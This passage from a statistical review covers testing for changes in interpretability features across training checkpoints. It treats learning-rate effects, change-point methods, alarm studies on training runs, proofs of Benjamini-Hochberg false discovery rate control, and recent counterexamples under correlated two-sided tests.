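Learning-rate schedules can greatly change the size of a feature's steps. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, a study of image encoders, Kakati (2026) raised the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.001 over 40 epochs of 500 batches each, then lowered it a thousandfold to 0.000001. A much milder decay is enough to spoil a test that uses one pooled standard deviation for the whole run. Suppose a feature's steps have a standard deviation of 1 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second. The pooled standard deviation is 0.71, so ordinary steps in the first half exceed the nominal 5% cut-off 16% of the time. A jump of five standard deviations in the second half would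 be only 0.7 pooled standard deviations, and the test would miss it. The researcher could divide each step by an estimate of the noise at that stage of training, or test only a stretch with a constant learning rate.

Uneven checkpoint spacing has a similar effect. Pythia's checkpoints come at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps. The difference between two consecutive checkpoints may therefore cover one update or a thousand, and this unevenness falls in the period when Ge and colleagues found that features change fastest. Starting the analysis after this period avoids the problem but misses the early changes.

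If activation norms grow during training, the researcher can rescale the activations before measuring the features. If a positive feature grows by a roughly constant percentage, taking logarithms also makes its differences comparable over time. Removing a linear trend is riskier. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, for example, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) studied grokking, in which accuracy on new examples rises long after a model has fitted its training data. For 24 of 26 settings of their method, a statistic computed from the weight norm dipped more deeply in every run that grokked than in any control run. After they removed a linear trend from the weight norm in each window, this held for none of the 26 settings. The comparison does not show whether the trend had produced the dip or removing it erased a real signal.

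### Testing each step or searching for a change-point

Change-point detection estimates where a series shifts from one level to another. It can detect smaller changes than a test of neighbouring points because it pools all the values between shifts. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, but on the successive steps of a language model's written reasoning rather than on training checkpoints.

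One study looked for the steps in a model's response that changed its chance of reaching its final answer. The researchers had the model continue 50 times from each step and counted how often it reached the original answer. The first method compared the counts at neighbouring steps with a z-test for a change of more than 0.1 in the probability, then applied BH at q = 0.05 across the steps of each response. The second fitted a series of flat segments, with a penalty for each extra segment. The researchers set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated flat series would show any change-point, and kept only changes that very probably exceeded 0.1 and that they could trace to a single step.

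In simulated series with one jump, they measured how often each method picked out exactly the right step. The ranges cover four model configurations.

| Method | Jump of 0.15 | Jump of 0.20 | Jump of 0.30 | Flat series with a false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-test, uncorrected | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
| z-test with BH | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% | at most 0.2% |
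| Change-point method | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | 0.01–0.04% |

Even at q = 0.5, BH had less power than the change-point method to detect jumps of 0.2 or less, because its individual tests were weak. Each test compared two sets of 50 continuations, and a difference may need to be about 0.28 to have an 80% chance of detection at that sample size. The change-point method pools 1,250 continuations in a segment of 25 steps.

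Pooling would not help as much with checkpoints as it did for Du and colleagues, who drew new continuations at every step, so their sampling errors were independent and averaged out. A researcher who measures every checkpoint on the same documents repeats much of the same sampling error each time. The feature's drift does not average out either, and if the penalty were set on flat series with independent noise, slow drift would produce change-points.

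Gradual change is another difficulty. When Du and colleagues simulated a rise spread evenly over five steps, their method attributed it to a single step in 81% of series. They estimated that such ramps were uncommon in their data, but features often form gradually during training. A method could therefore correctly detect that a feature changed but misdate the change.

One proposal is to combine the method with BH by computing one p-value per feature. The researcher would compare the largest change-point statistic in the feature's path with the largest in simulated paths that contain no change. Using the maximum accounts for the search over time, and BH then corrects for the number of features. The p-values would be valid only if the simulated paths reproduced the drift and serial correlation of real training.

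### Alarms on real training runs

Two studies from late 2026 tested alarms on training runs in which the researchers knew what had happened. Both monitored summary signals rather than thousands of features.

Karlov and Kravatskiy froze layers, removed weights or cut the learning rate during the training of a small image classifier, and tried to detect these interventions from the weight norm alone. Their main statistic estimates how many independent directions the recent path of the norm seems to cover. They raised an alarm when the statistic's median over the latest two windows fell more than 8.83% below its median over the previous three. They chose this threshold using control runs with no intervention or with larger batches.

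On new runs with the intervention at the same step as before, the rule detected 27 of 28 strong interventions and raised no alarm on 16 comparison records. Some of those records were rescaled or smoothed copies of unchanged runs, so they give less evidence about false alarms than 16 separate runs would. When Karlov and Kravatskiy varied the time of the intervention, the rule detected 19 of 30, raised the alarm too early in six, and raised false alarms in five of ten unchanged runs. A simpler statistic, the average absolute change between successive weight norms, detected all 30 with no false alarms.

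A threshold that works at one stage of training may fail at another. Some statistics drift a great deal even without any intervention. In the unchanged runs, a measure of how many directions the weight updates occupied rose by 40% between the windows before and after the step where other runs had their intervention. A before-and-after test could easily have attributed that rise to the intervention.

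The same researchers also tried to predict spikes in a transformer's training loss. The dimension statistic predicted 22 of 23 spikes, and a measure of the loss curve's roughness predicted all 23. Each produced 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates. That rate may be tolerable for one signal, but across 32,768 features it would produce about 64,000 false alarms in 8,000 updates.

Kakati trained encoders on synthetic images with three known properties, such as overall energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati measured how well a linear model could predict these properties from the encoder's features. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the predictions improved and then abruptly worsened, while the training loss kept falling. Kakati applied three standard change-point methods to the loss and other signals that a researcher could compute without knowing the properties.

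The best combinations of signal and change-point method, chosen after the fact, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in 9 of 26 cases. One of them also raised alarms in 2 of the 13 runs without a decline, and others raised alarms in five to seven of those runs. These failures came mostly from the signals. Kakati had first computed one signal, LiDAR, in a way that mistakenly used knowledge of the images' properties. With this version, two of the same change-point methods detected 23 to 25 of the 26 declines with at most one false alarm, but a real training run would not have that information. This suggests that, in a search over internal features, the choice of what to measure can matter more than the choice of detector.

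### What control runs can calibrate

A control run shows how a signal moves when the event of interest does not happen. In one version of the analysis, Kakati subtracted the control runs' typical change at the same epoch from the signal's change, then divided by the control runs' usual variability. This removes movements that the schedule causes in every run, without assuming that the signal is stationary. For one signal, the adjustment greatly reduced false alarms and kept about the same number of timely ones. For another, it added timely alarms in only one of the two versions of the model Kakati trained, and in that version there were also alarms in most of the runs without a decline.

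The control runs have to resemble the monitored ones. Kakati's control runs used the same training schedule but images with a different distribution of shapes, and the thresholds had no guaranteed false alarm rate. Each version of the model also had only four controls. Even if a fifth run were exchangeable with them, it would have a one in five chance of producing the largest statistic. Kakati set the threshold 10% above the largest control value, which lowers the chance of a false alarm by an unknown amount.

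If the schedule changes, old controls no longer show normal variation. A threshold set while the learning rate is high will miss changes after the rate falls, and one set while the rate is low will flag changes constantly if the rate rises again. Some developers also switch to higher-quality data while they lower the learning rate. Comparing against a control that keeps both the old data and the old rate can measure their combined effect on a feature, but not how much of it comes from the data.

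To separate the effect of the new data from that of the new learning-rate schedule, the researcher can branch the run just before the switch. Both branches use the new schedule, but one gets the new data and the other keeps the old data. Comparing a feature at the same step in both branches cancels the effect of the schedule, as long as that effect does not depend on the data. Repeating the pair with several seeds gives one difference per seed, and the researcher can test these differences in the same way as changes across reruns. The researcher can branch a finished public run only if the developer also released what is needed to resume training, including the optimizer's state and the data.

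## Independence and positive dependence: when Benjamini-Hochberg controls the rate

The proofs that BH keeps the FDR at or below q require a valid p-value for every feature and an assumption about how the p-values of different features depend on each other. The two main assumptions are independence and a form of positive dependence called PRDS. Both proofs start by splitting the FDR into contributions from individual unchanged features.

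### The false discovery rate as a sum

Suppose a researcher tests m features, of which m₀ have not changed. If BH rejects r hypotheses, they are exactly the ones with p-values at or below rq/m. Each unchanged feature below that cut-off adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion. Averaging over repetitions of the study gives

FDR = Σᵢ Σᵣ (1/r) × P(pᵢ ≤ rq/m and R = r),

where i runs over the unchanged features, r runs from 1 to m, and R is the number of rejections. This formula holds under any dependence.

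If each of the m₀ unchanged features contributes at most q/m to the FDR, where m is the total number of features, the FDR is at most q × m₀/m. With 32,768 features, of which 1,000 changed, and q = 0.10, the limit is about 0.000003 per unchanged feature and 0.097 in total. The per-feature limit is hard to prove because a small pᵢ makes a larger number of rejections, R, more likely.

### The proof under independence

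Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, separates pᵢ from R by setting pᵢ to zero.

1. Let Rᵢ be the number of rejections when BH runs on the same p-values with pᵢ replaced by 0. It depends only on the other p-values.
2. If pᵢ ≤ rq/m, then R = r exactly when Rᵢ = r. R is the largest r for which at least r p-values are at or below rq/m. Since pᵢ already counts towards the total at rank r and every higher rank, moving it to zero changes none of those totals.
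3. Independence now gives P(pᵢ ≤ rq/m and Rᵢ = r) = P(pᵢ ≤ rq/m) × P(Rᵢ = r).
4. Because pᵢ is valid, P(pᵢ ≤ rq/m) is at most rq/m. The r cancels the 1/r in the sum and leaves (q/m) × P(Rᵢ = r).
5. BH always rejects a p-value of zero, so Rᵢ is between 1 and m and its probabilities add up to 1. The feature therefore contributes at most q/m.

Step 3 requires each unchanged feature's p-value to be independent of all the others, but the changed features' p-values can depend on one another in any way. Step 4 needs only an inequality, so the proof also covers sign-flip p-values, which can take only certain values.

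The cancellation in step 4 works because the BH thresholds are proportional to rank. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) showed in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* that if the thresholds grew faster or slower than rank, the FDR would depend on how strong the real effects were.

### The proof under positive dependence

Features in one network are rarely independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the Benjamini-Hochberg bound on the false discovery rate also holds when the p-values have positive regression dependence on the subset of true nulls (PRDS).

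The definition uses increasing sets. A set D of possible lists of p-values is increasing if raising any p-value in one of its lists always gives another list in D. For example, the lists for which BH rejects at most 50 hypotheses form an increasing set, because raising a p-value can't add rejections. The p-values are PRDS if, for every unchanged feature i and every increasing set D,

P(the p-values are in D | pᵢ ≤ x)

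never falls as x rises. Roughly, a larger p-value for an unchanged feature must make larger p-values for the other features more likely. Benjamini and Yekutieli conditioned on pᵢ = x, which is a slightly stronger requirement, but the version above is enough for the proof that Wang gives.

1. Let βᵣ = P(R ≥ r | pᵢ ≤ rq/m) for r from 1 to m, and let βₘ₊₁ = 0.
2. The lists for which R ≤ r form an increasing set. By PRDS, their probability does not fall when the condition loosens from pᵢ ≤ rq/m to pᵢ ≤ (r + 1)q/m. The probability that R ≥ r + 1 therefore does not rise, so P(R ≥ r + 1 | pᵢ ≤ rq/m) is at least βᵣ₊₁.
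3. Subtracting this from βᵣ shows that P(R = r | pᵢ ≤ rq/m) is at most βᵣ − βᵣ₊₁.
4. Because pᵢ is valid, (1/r) × P(pᵢ ≤ rq/m) is at most q/m. The feature's total contribution is therefore at most (q/m) × [(β₁ − β₂) + (β₂ − β₃) + ... + (βₘ − βₘ₊₁)].
5. Everything in the brackets cancels except β₁, which is at most 1, so the contribution is again at most q/m.

PRDS enters only at step 2 and validity only at step 4.

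Even when BH controls the FDR, positive dependence can produce a single list with many false alarms. The MIT notes on multiple testing give an extreme example in which every null hypothesis is true and all the p-values are identical. These p-values are PRDS, and the FDR is exactly q. With 32,768 features and q = 0.10, BH would flag nothing in 90% of studies and every feature in the other 10%, an average of 3,277 false alarms per study. If the p-values were independent, the average would be at most about 0.2.

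### One-sided tests with normal errors

The main practical case of PRDS is a set of one-sided tests on normally distributed statistics. Let zᵢ be feature i's average change divided by its standard error, with large values giving small p-values. Suppose the statistics are jointly normal with variance 1, and let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between zᵢ and zⱼ. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that PRDS holds if ρᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every unchanged feature i and every other feature j.

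Their argument fixes zᵢ at some value z. The mean of zⱼ is then

μⱼ + ρᵢⱼ(z − μᵢ),

where μᵢ and μⱼ are the overall means, and the variances and correlations of the other statistics do not depend on z. If no ρᵢⱼ is negative, raising z can only move the other statistics up and their p-values down.

The positive dependence condition allows any correlation between two features that both changed. But in a test for a rise, a feature that fell also counts as a true null, so the condition applies to it too.

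Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, note that the condition is also necessary for PRDS in this setting, so a single negative correlation involving a true null breaks PRDS. The FDR may still be at or below q, because PRDS is sufficient but not necessary for control. When the FDR does exceed q, the excess can be small. Lyu and Wang (2026), in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, give an artificial example of eight tests with an FDR of 1.05q.

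A t-test uses an estimated standard error, so its statistic is only approximately normal. Benjamini and Yekutieli's result covers one-sided t-tests that share one estimate of the noise. Tests of features normally estimate the noise separately for each feature, so the normal case applies to them only approximately. The approximation improves with more documents.

### Correlated errors and correlated changes

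The correlations in this condition are between estimation errors. Suppose two features both become more active after training on computer code. If the researcher compares two fixed checkpoints, the features' true changes are fixed numbers, so they create no correlation between the tests. The correlation comes from the choice of documents. If samples that overstate one feature's change tend to overstate the other's, the errors are positively correlated, whether or not either feature changed.

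Benjamini and Yekutieli describe a similar situation in clinical trials that measure many outcomes on the same patients. Differences between patients affect all the outcomes and tend to make the test statistics positively correlated. The treatment may create negative correlations between the outcomes it affects, but PRDS allows them because the null hypotheses for those outcomes are false.

If the claim is about a training recipe, variation between reruns is also part of the error. Two features with no average change may rise together in some reruns and fall together in others. Their errors are then positively correlated, even if the researcher measures each run on enough documents to make sampling error negligible.

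### Do feature tests meet the condition?

Measuring every feature on the same documents often makes the errors positively correlated. For example, if several features' activations change more on long mathematical proofs than on other text, a sample with too many proofs will overstate all of those changes. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that PRDS holds, even without normality, if one hidden variable accounts for all the dependence and every statistic tends to rise with it. But if some features rise on proofs while others fall, the errors of the two groups will be negatively correlated with each other.

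Near-duplicate features have strongly correlated errors because they respond to almost the same text. If 40 unchanged features are nearly identical, BH will usually flag all of them or none, which is compatible with PRDS.

Mutually exclusive features can have negatively correlated errors. If two features each fire on 10% of tokens and never on the same one, the correlation between their firing indicators is −0.11. If each fires on 1% of tokens, it is −0.01. These correlations are within one checkpoint, but the test uses changes between two. The changes are negatively correlated if, on some documents, the second checkpoint activates feature B where the first activated feature A. This cannot happen if the two features never fire in the same document. In that case, at least one of their changes is zero in every document, so the covariance between the changes is minus the product of their means,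 which is zero if either mean is zero.

Autoencoders that keep exactly k features active on every token force some negative correlations. Let Dᵢ be the change in the number of tokens in a document on which feature i fires. The total number of firings is the same at both checkpoints, so the changes add up to zero over all the features, and

Var(Dᵢ) + Σⱼ Cov(Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = 0,

where j runs over the other features. Every feature whose firing count varies must therefore have a negative covariance with at least one other feature. If the researcher tests all the features for a rise in frequency and the statistics are jointly normal, PRDS cannot hold unless the only true nulls are features whose count never varies.

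The effect of this negative correlation depends on how it is spread across features. If all 32,768 features have equal variances and compete equally, the correlation between any two is −0.00003. If a feature competes with just five others, its average correlation with them is −0.2. BatchTopK fixes the number of active features per batch instead of per token, so the constraint is looser for single documents. Subtracting the average change over all features from each feature's change has a similar effect, because it also makes the changes sum to zero.

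Chi and colleagues proved that if the null p-values have a weak form of negative dependence, the FDR of BH is at most q × (3.18 − log q), however many tests there are. At q = 0.10 this bound is 0.55, which is a weak guarantee. The result also does not cover a mixture of positive and negative correlations, which a dictionary of features is likely to have.

### Estimating the correlations

Because the documents are independent samples, the correlation between two average changes equals the correlation between the two features' changes within single documents. The researcher already has these changes, so they can estimate it as

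ρ̂ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (dₖᵢ − d̄ᵢ)(dₖⱼ − d̄ⱼ) / [(n − 1)sᵢsⱼ],

where dₖᵢ is feature i's change in document k, d̄ᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of those changes, and n is the number of documents.

Large negative correlation estimates can make the condition for PRDS implausible, but no set of estimates can prove PRDS. With 32,768 features there are about 537 million pairs, and with 1,000 documents the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03. Even if all the features were independent, about half the estimates would be negative, and the lowest would be nearly −0.2. The researcher also doesn't know which features are true nulls. PRDS concerns the whole joint distribution, so non-negative correlations are enough only if the statistics are jointly normal, an assumption that is least certain for rare features.

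The average strength of the correlations is easier to estimate. For independent features, the average squared estimate is about 1/(n − 1), so subtracting this from the observed average removes most of the bias. If the average squared estimate is 0.011 with 1,000 documents, the corrected value is 0.010, or a root-mean-square correlation of 0.1. The researcher can calculate the average without computing every correlation. If the researcher centres each feature's changes and scales them so that their squares add up to 1, the sum of squared correlations over all pairs of features equals the sum of squared entries in a matrix with one row and one column per document.

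### Correlations created by the choice of checkpoints

Comparing more than two checkpoints creates further correlations, even within a single feature. Suppose a feature's measured value at checkpoint s is yₛ = μₛ + εₛ, where the errors εₛ are independent with variance σ².

If the researcher compares checkpoints 1 and 2 with the same baseline, checkpoint 0, the differences are y₁ − y₀ and y₂ − y₀. Each has variance 2σ², and both contain −ε₀, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is +1/2. If the baseline measurement is too low by chance, the feature appears to rise at both later checkpoints. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that one-sided comparisons of several treatments with one control meet the conditions for BH, and a single feature's baseline comparisons have the same structure.

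When each checkpoint is compared with the one before it, neighbouring differences are negatively correlated. The difference y₁ − y₀ contains +ε₁, while y₂ − y₁ contains −ε₁, so their covariance is −σ² and their correlation is −1/2. If the measurement at checkpoint 1 is too high, the feature appears to rise and then fall. One-sided tests for a rise at each step are therefore not PRDS. Chi and colleagues found the same kind of negative dependence in comparisons between neighbouring players in a ranking.

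If the errors are normally distributed, a false alarm at the one-sided 0.05 level in one baseline comparison raises the chance of a false alarm in another from 5% to 24%. With two successive differences, a false alarm in one lowers the chance of a false alarm in the other to about 0.1%.

If two features' errors have correlation ρ at every checkpoint, the change in one feature over the first step and the change in the other over the second have correlation −ρ/2. A family of successive differences can therefore violate PRDS even if all features are positively correlated within each step. Comparing every pair of checkpoints produces correlations of both signs. Benjamini and Yekutieli noted that PRDS fails for such pairwise comparisons, although simulations suggested that BH still controlled the FDR.

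In practice, researchers usually measure every checkpoint on the same documents, so the errors are not independent. Let c be the correlation between the errors at neighbouring checkpoints and c′ the correlation between those at checkpoints 0 and 2. If the variances are still equal, the correlation between successive differences is

(2c − 1 − c′) / [2(1 − c)],

and the correlation between the two baseline comparisons is

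½ √[(1 − c′)/(1 − c)].

The results for c = 0.9 depend heavily on c′.

| Error correlation between checkpoints 0 and 2 | Successive differences | Comparisons with checkpoint 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.81 | −0.05 | +0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0 | +0.71 |
| 0.70 | +0.50 | +0.87 |

In the first row, all three errors share a common part that cancels in every difference, so the correlations are the same as with independent errors. In the last row, documents on which the feature rose more than average in the first step tend to show the same in the second. Baseline comparisons can also be negatively correlated if checkpoints 1 and 2 each resemble checkpoint 0 more than each other. The researcher should therefore estimate these correlations from the documents instead of assuming +1/2 or −1/2.

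One way to remove the correlation between steps is to use a separate set of documents for each comparison. Both checkpoints in a comparison still run on the same text, which keeps the advantage of pairing, but the errors in different comparisons are independent. This requires more documents and does not remove the correlations between features within a comparison.

### Weak dependence with many tests

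Other results drop the requirement of positive correlation and assume instead that the dependence is weak. An identity from Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, helps explain why this can work:

FDP = q × (m₀/m) × G(τ)/τ.

Here τ = qR/m is the cut-off that BH chooses, and G(τ) is the share of unchanged features with p-values at or below it. If these p-values are uniform and only weakly dependent, G(t) approaches t as the number of tests grows, because chance variation across features averages out. The false discovery proportion then settles near q × m₀/m.

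This averaging works only if BH rejects a reasonable number of hypotheses. If BH at q = 0.10 rejects 1,000 of 32,768 hypotheses, about 97 unchanged features should fall below a fixed cut-off at the same p-value threshold, and with independent tests that count would typically vary by about 10. If BH rejects only ten, the expected count is about one, and the actual count could easily be zero or two. Datta and Dey (2026) summarise the theory in *Some Asymptotic Results on Multiple Testing under Weak Dependence*. John Storey and colleagues proved control under weak dependence when the share of rejected hypotheses stays above zero, and Gontscharuk and Finner showed that weak dependence alone is not enough if that share can shrink to zero.

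Farcomeni (2007), in *Some Results on the Control of the False Discovery Rate under Dependence*, gave specific conditions for ordered tests, such as p-values that form a stationary sequence in which dependence fades quickly enough with distance. Features have no natural order because their dictionary indices are arbitrary. Checkpoints are ordered, but there are usually too few of them for a large-sample result, and training is not stationary.

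These asymptotic results show that the FDR approaches the target as the number of tests grows, but they do not bound how far above the target it could be with 32,768 tests. They also assume that the dependence structure stays fixed as the number of tests grows, as Shang and Guo (2026) point out in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*. A larger autoencoder may not satisfy this assumption, because it can split one feature into several related ones. Shang and Guo prove FDR bounds for normal statistics that hold for any number of tests, as does Wei (2026) in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, but these bounds are larger than q.

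Testing more features does not average out the effect of a factor that they all share. Suppose the errors in a set of one-sided tests all have a correlation of 0.1 with one another. On average, 0.6% of unchanged features have a statistic above 2.5. However many features there are, that share rises to 2.4% when the shared factor is two standard deviations above its mean and falls to 0.05% when the factor is two standard deviations below. *New procedures controlling the false discovery proportion via Romano-Wolf's heuristic* (2013) notes that with equal correlations, the false discovery proportion can stay random as the number of tests goes to infinity, and can exceed q.

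Sun measured this variation in simulations of 10,000 two-sided tests, with 90% of the null hypotheses true and q = 0.10. The average false discovery proportion was 0.09 both for independent errors and for errors with a root-mean-square correlation of 0.1. But the correlation raised the proportion's standard deviation from 0.011 to 0.052, so a list with 15% false discoveries would not be unusual.

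## Two-sided tests on correlated features

A search for changed features usually needs two-sided tests, because training can strengthen or weaken a feature. The proof that BH controls the FDR under positive correlation covers only one-sided tests. In Sun's simulations of two-sided tests, the average false discovery proportion stayed below q, but no theorem guaranteed this. A counterexample in July 2026 showed that the FDR can exceed q when BH is applied to correlated two-sided tests with normal errors, which statisticians had long believed could not happen.

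### Why positive correlation is not enough

The two-sided p-value of feature i is

pᵢ = 2[1 − Φ(|zᵢ|)],

where zᵢ is its test statistic and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A small p-value can come from either tail, and the two tails pull a correlated feature in opposite directions.

Suppose feature A has not changed and feature B has risen, so that B's statistic averages 4. The two statistics have a correlation of 0.5. If A's statistic is 0, its p-value is 1, and B's statistic exceeds 3 with probability 88%. That probability rises to 99.8% if A's statistic is 3 and falls to 28% if it is −3. These last two cases are equally likely and give A the same two-sided p-value, 0.0027, so given that p-value, B's statistic exceeds 3 with probability only 64%. A smaller p-value for A therefore makes a small p-value for B less likely, which violates PRDS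 even though the correlation is positive.

This problem comes from correlations between unchanged and changed features, not between two unchanged features. If two unchanged features are correlated, positively or negatively, their two-sided p-values tend to be small together, so a pair of mutually exclusive features is less of a concern here than in one-sided tests.

Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, reviews why statisticians trusted BH for two-sided tests on correlated data. Reiner-Benaim (2007) combined theory for small cases with simulations, and Kim and van de Wiel (2008) added extensive simulations. In a 2010 review, Benjamini wrote that control "holds for two-sided z-tests with any correlation structure", although a complete proof was missing. In 2023, Sarkar reported that the answer to whether BH controls the FDR for these tests was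 still "generally believed to be yes".

### Dobriban's counterexample

The counterexample has three groups of tests and one shared random factor W, which follows a standard normal distribution.

| Group | Share of tests | Mean of the statistic | Effect of the shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True nulls | 96% | 0 | +0.3W |
| Moderate effects | 1% | 2.4 | −0.3W |
| Strong effects | 3% | 4.4 | −0.72W |

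Each statistic also has independent normal noise that brings its variance to 1, so every p-value is valid on its own. W is first held fixed to work out what BH does with a very large number of tests at q = 0.01, and the result is then averaged over W.

1. At W = 0, the true nulls have a standard deviation of 0.954 instead of 1, so extreme values are rarer than their p-values imply. BH rejects about 2.7% of the hypotheses, and only 0.5% of those rejections are false.
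2. At W = −2, the nulls shift to a mean of −0.6, which puts more of them in the tails. The real effects become stronger. BH rejects every statistic beyond about 3.6 in either direction, and 2.5% of the rejections are false.
3. At W = 2, the nulls shift just as far the other way, but the real effects become weaker. With fewer small p-values to support it, the BH cut-off moves out to about 5.1. BH rejects only 0.004% of the hypotheses, and 3.4% of the rejections are false.

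The false share is higher at W = 2 because the same shift increases a null feature's chance of passing the cut-off by a larger factor further out in the tail. The shift makes a null feature 2.6 times as likely to pass a cut-off of 3.6 as its p-value implies, and 3.5 times as likely to pass one of 5.1.

To turn this into a proof, Dobriban divided the range of W from −5 to 5 into 1,000 intervals and computed a lower bound on the FDP in each, accounting for rounding errors. Together, the bounds show that the FDR exceeds 0.0104 for any sufficiently large number of tests. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Pro, found the proof, and Dobriban checked it. Dividing each range's contribution to the FDR by the range's probability gives the average FDP in that range.

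| Size of W | Share of studies | Average FDP if W is negative | Average FDP if W is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 68% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 to 2 | 27% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2 to 3 | 4.3% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| 3 to 4 | 0.26% | 8.9% | 39% |
| 4 to 5 | 0.006% | 20% | 87% |

Most studies have a false discovery proportion (FDP) below 1%. The excess comes from the roughly 2% of studies in which W is above 2. If the positive side behaved like the negative side, the total would be about 0.0095, below the nominal level.

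The example does not need negative correlations. The nulls and the real effects respond to W in opposite directions, but reversing the sign of every null statistic makes every correlation in the model positive and leaves all the two-sided p-values unchanged. A researcher who finds only positive correlations among features therefore cannot rule out this kind of failure.

Earlier simulations missed the excess partly because it is small. Dobriban simulated 100,000 data sets each with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tests, using q = 0.01. With 20,000 tests, the estimated FDR was 0.01036, with a 95% interval from 0.01016 to 0.01056. The intervals for 5,000 and 10,000 tests included 0.01, so it is unclear whether the FDR exceeds q in those cases.

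### How large the excess can be

Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed worse examples for every level q. At q = 0.05, the worst-case FDR is at least 0.0629 for two-sided tests and at least 0.0810 for one-sided tests.

The one-sided construction is easier to follow. Nearly all the hypotheses are true nulls that rise slightly with a shared factor W, while a small group of real effects falls with it. As the number of tests grows and the share of real effects shrinks, the FDP approaches

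- q if W is negative,
- q × exp(W²/2) if W is between 0 and √(2 log(1/q)),
- 1 if W is larger than that.

At q = 0.05, half of all studies have an FDP of 5%. It reaches 37% at W = 2, and in the 0.7% of studies with W above 2.45, nearly every discovery is false. Averaging over W gives

q√(log(1/q)/π) + q/2 + P(W > √(2 log(1/q))),

which is 0.0810. The two-sided construction works similarly, but its FDP stays at q until W falls below −1.

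Every correlation in the two-sided example is positive, but the one-sided example needs negative correlations between true nulls and real effects, because without them the p-values would be PRDS. In both examples the true nulls are positively correlated with one another, so positive dependence among unchanged features is not enough to guarantee that BH controls the false discovery rate.

The excess also grows relative to q as q shrinks. For one-sided tests, Lei's bound is 1.4 times q at q = 0.20, 1.8 times at 0.01 and 2.1 times at 0.001. The ratio eventually exceeds any fixed number, which rules out a guarantee such as "the FDR is never more than twice q". But the ratio grows only like the square root of log(1/q), so a smaller q still lowers the bound.

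These are limits for very large families of tests, and an ordinary family may be far from them. Wei calculated the FDR for 199 true nulls with correlations of 0.09 and one strong effect negatively correlated with them. At q = 0.05, the FDR was slightly below q for both one-sided and two-sided tests, but at q = 0.005 it exceeded q by 1.1% of q for one-sided tests and 0.3% for two-sided tests.

### What normality guarantees

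The same paper proves an upper bound that holds for any number of tests and any correlations if the statistics of the true nulls are jointly normal. The proof has four steps. Let π₀ = m₀/m be the share of true nulls.

1. Suppose at least a share x of the R rejections are false, so that the number of false rejections V is at least xR. All V of their p-values are at or below qR/m, which is at most qV/(xm).
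2. The V-th smallest p-value among the true nulls is therefore at or below Vt/m₀, where t = π₀q/x. In other words, BH at level t would reject something even if it ran on the true nulls alone.
3. For two-sided tests, the probability of this is at most e × t, where e is about 2.718. Proving this was Wei's main contribution.
4. The probability that the FDP is at least x is then at most u/x, where u = e × π₀ × q. Averaging over x from 0 to 1 gives

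FDR ≤ u(1 + log(1/u)),

if u is below 1. For one-sided tests, u is twice as large.

If nearly all features are unchanged, the two-sided bound is about 0.41 at q = 0.05 and 0.125 at q = 0.01. If no features changed, step 3 alone gives a smaller bound of e × q, or 0.136 and 0.027 at the same levels of q. Even a few changed features raise the bound because the theorem allows their p-values to depend on the unchanged features in any way, including ways that no set of normal statistics could produce.

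The table combines Lei's lower bounds on the worst case with Wei's upper bounds for a share of true nulls close to 1.

| Level q | Two-sided, at least | Two-sided, at most | One-sided, at least | One-sided, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.125 | 0.018 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0.081 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.121 | 0.63 | 0.152 | 0.87 |

To guarantee an FDR of 10% from the two-sided bound, a researcher must run BH at about q = 0.0075, which is slightly stricter than BY for 32,768 features. FDR control limits the average proportion of false discoveries over repeated experiments, but step 4 also limits the chance that a single list has a high proportion. At q = 0.01, the chance that at least half the discoveries are false is at most 5.4%.

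### Sharper results for particular kinds of correlation

The gap between the bounds narrows if every statistic is a combination of a few shared factors and independent noise. Lei showed that with one factor, the worst-case FDR for small q is about q√(log(1/q)/π) for one-sided tests and half that for two-sided tests. Wei proved the same for any fixed number of factors. These results are limits as q approaches zero, so they don't guarantee a specific FDR at q = 0.05.

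A few topics in the text could act as shared factors, but a dictionary of features probably needs many more factors because near-duplicate features are correlated beyond what a common topic explains. As Wei points out, K separate pairs of correlated tests require at least K factors, so thousands of such pairs would need thousands of factors.

Shang and Guo assumed instead that the correlation between two tests falls as the distance between their positions in a list grows. It only has to fall slightly faster than 1/log(distance), which is slow. At q = 0.05, when every null hypothesis is true, their bound on the FDR is about 14.6 times q, or 0.73, even in an example where neighbouring tests have correlations of at most 0.06. With 32,768 tests, the bound for arbitrary dependence is smaller than this. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that the FDR cannot keep growing with the number of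 tests under these conditions.

Features have no natural order, but the theorem still applies if at least one ordering of them satisfies the condition, because BH ignores order. Placing related features next to each other could help with small clusters, but not with a topic that affects thousands of features at once, because some of them must end up far apart. In the same example, 10,000 features could all be correlated with one another only if the correlations were 0.0012 or less.

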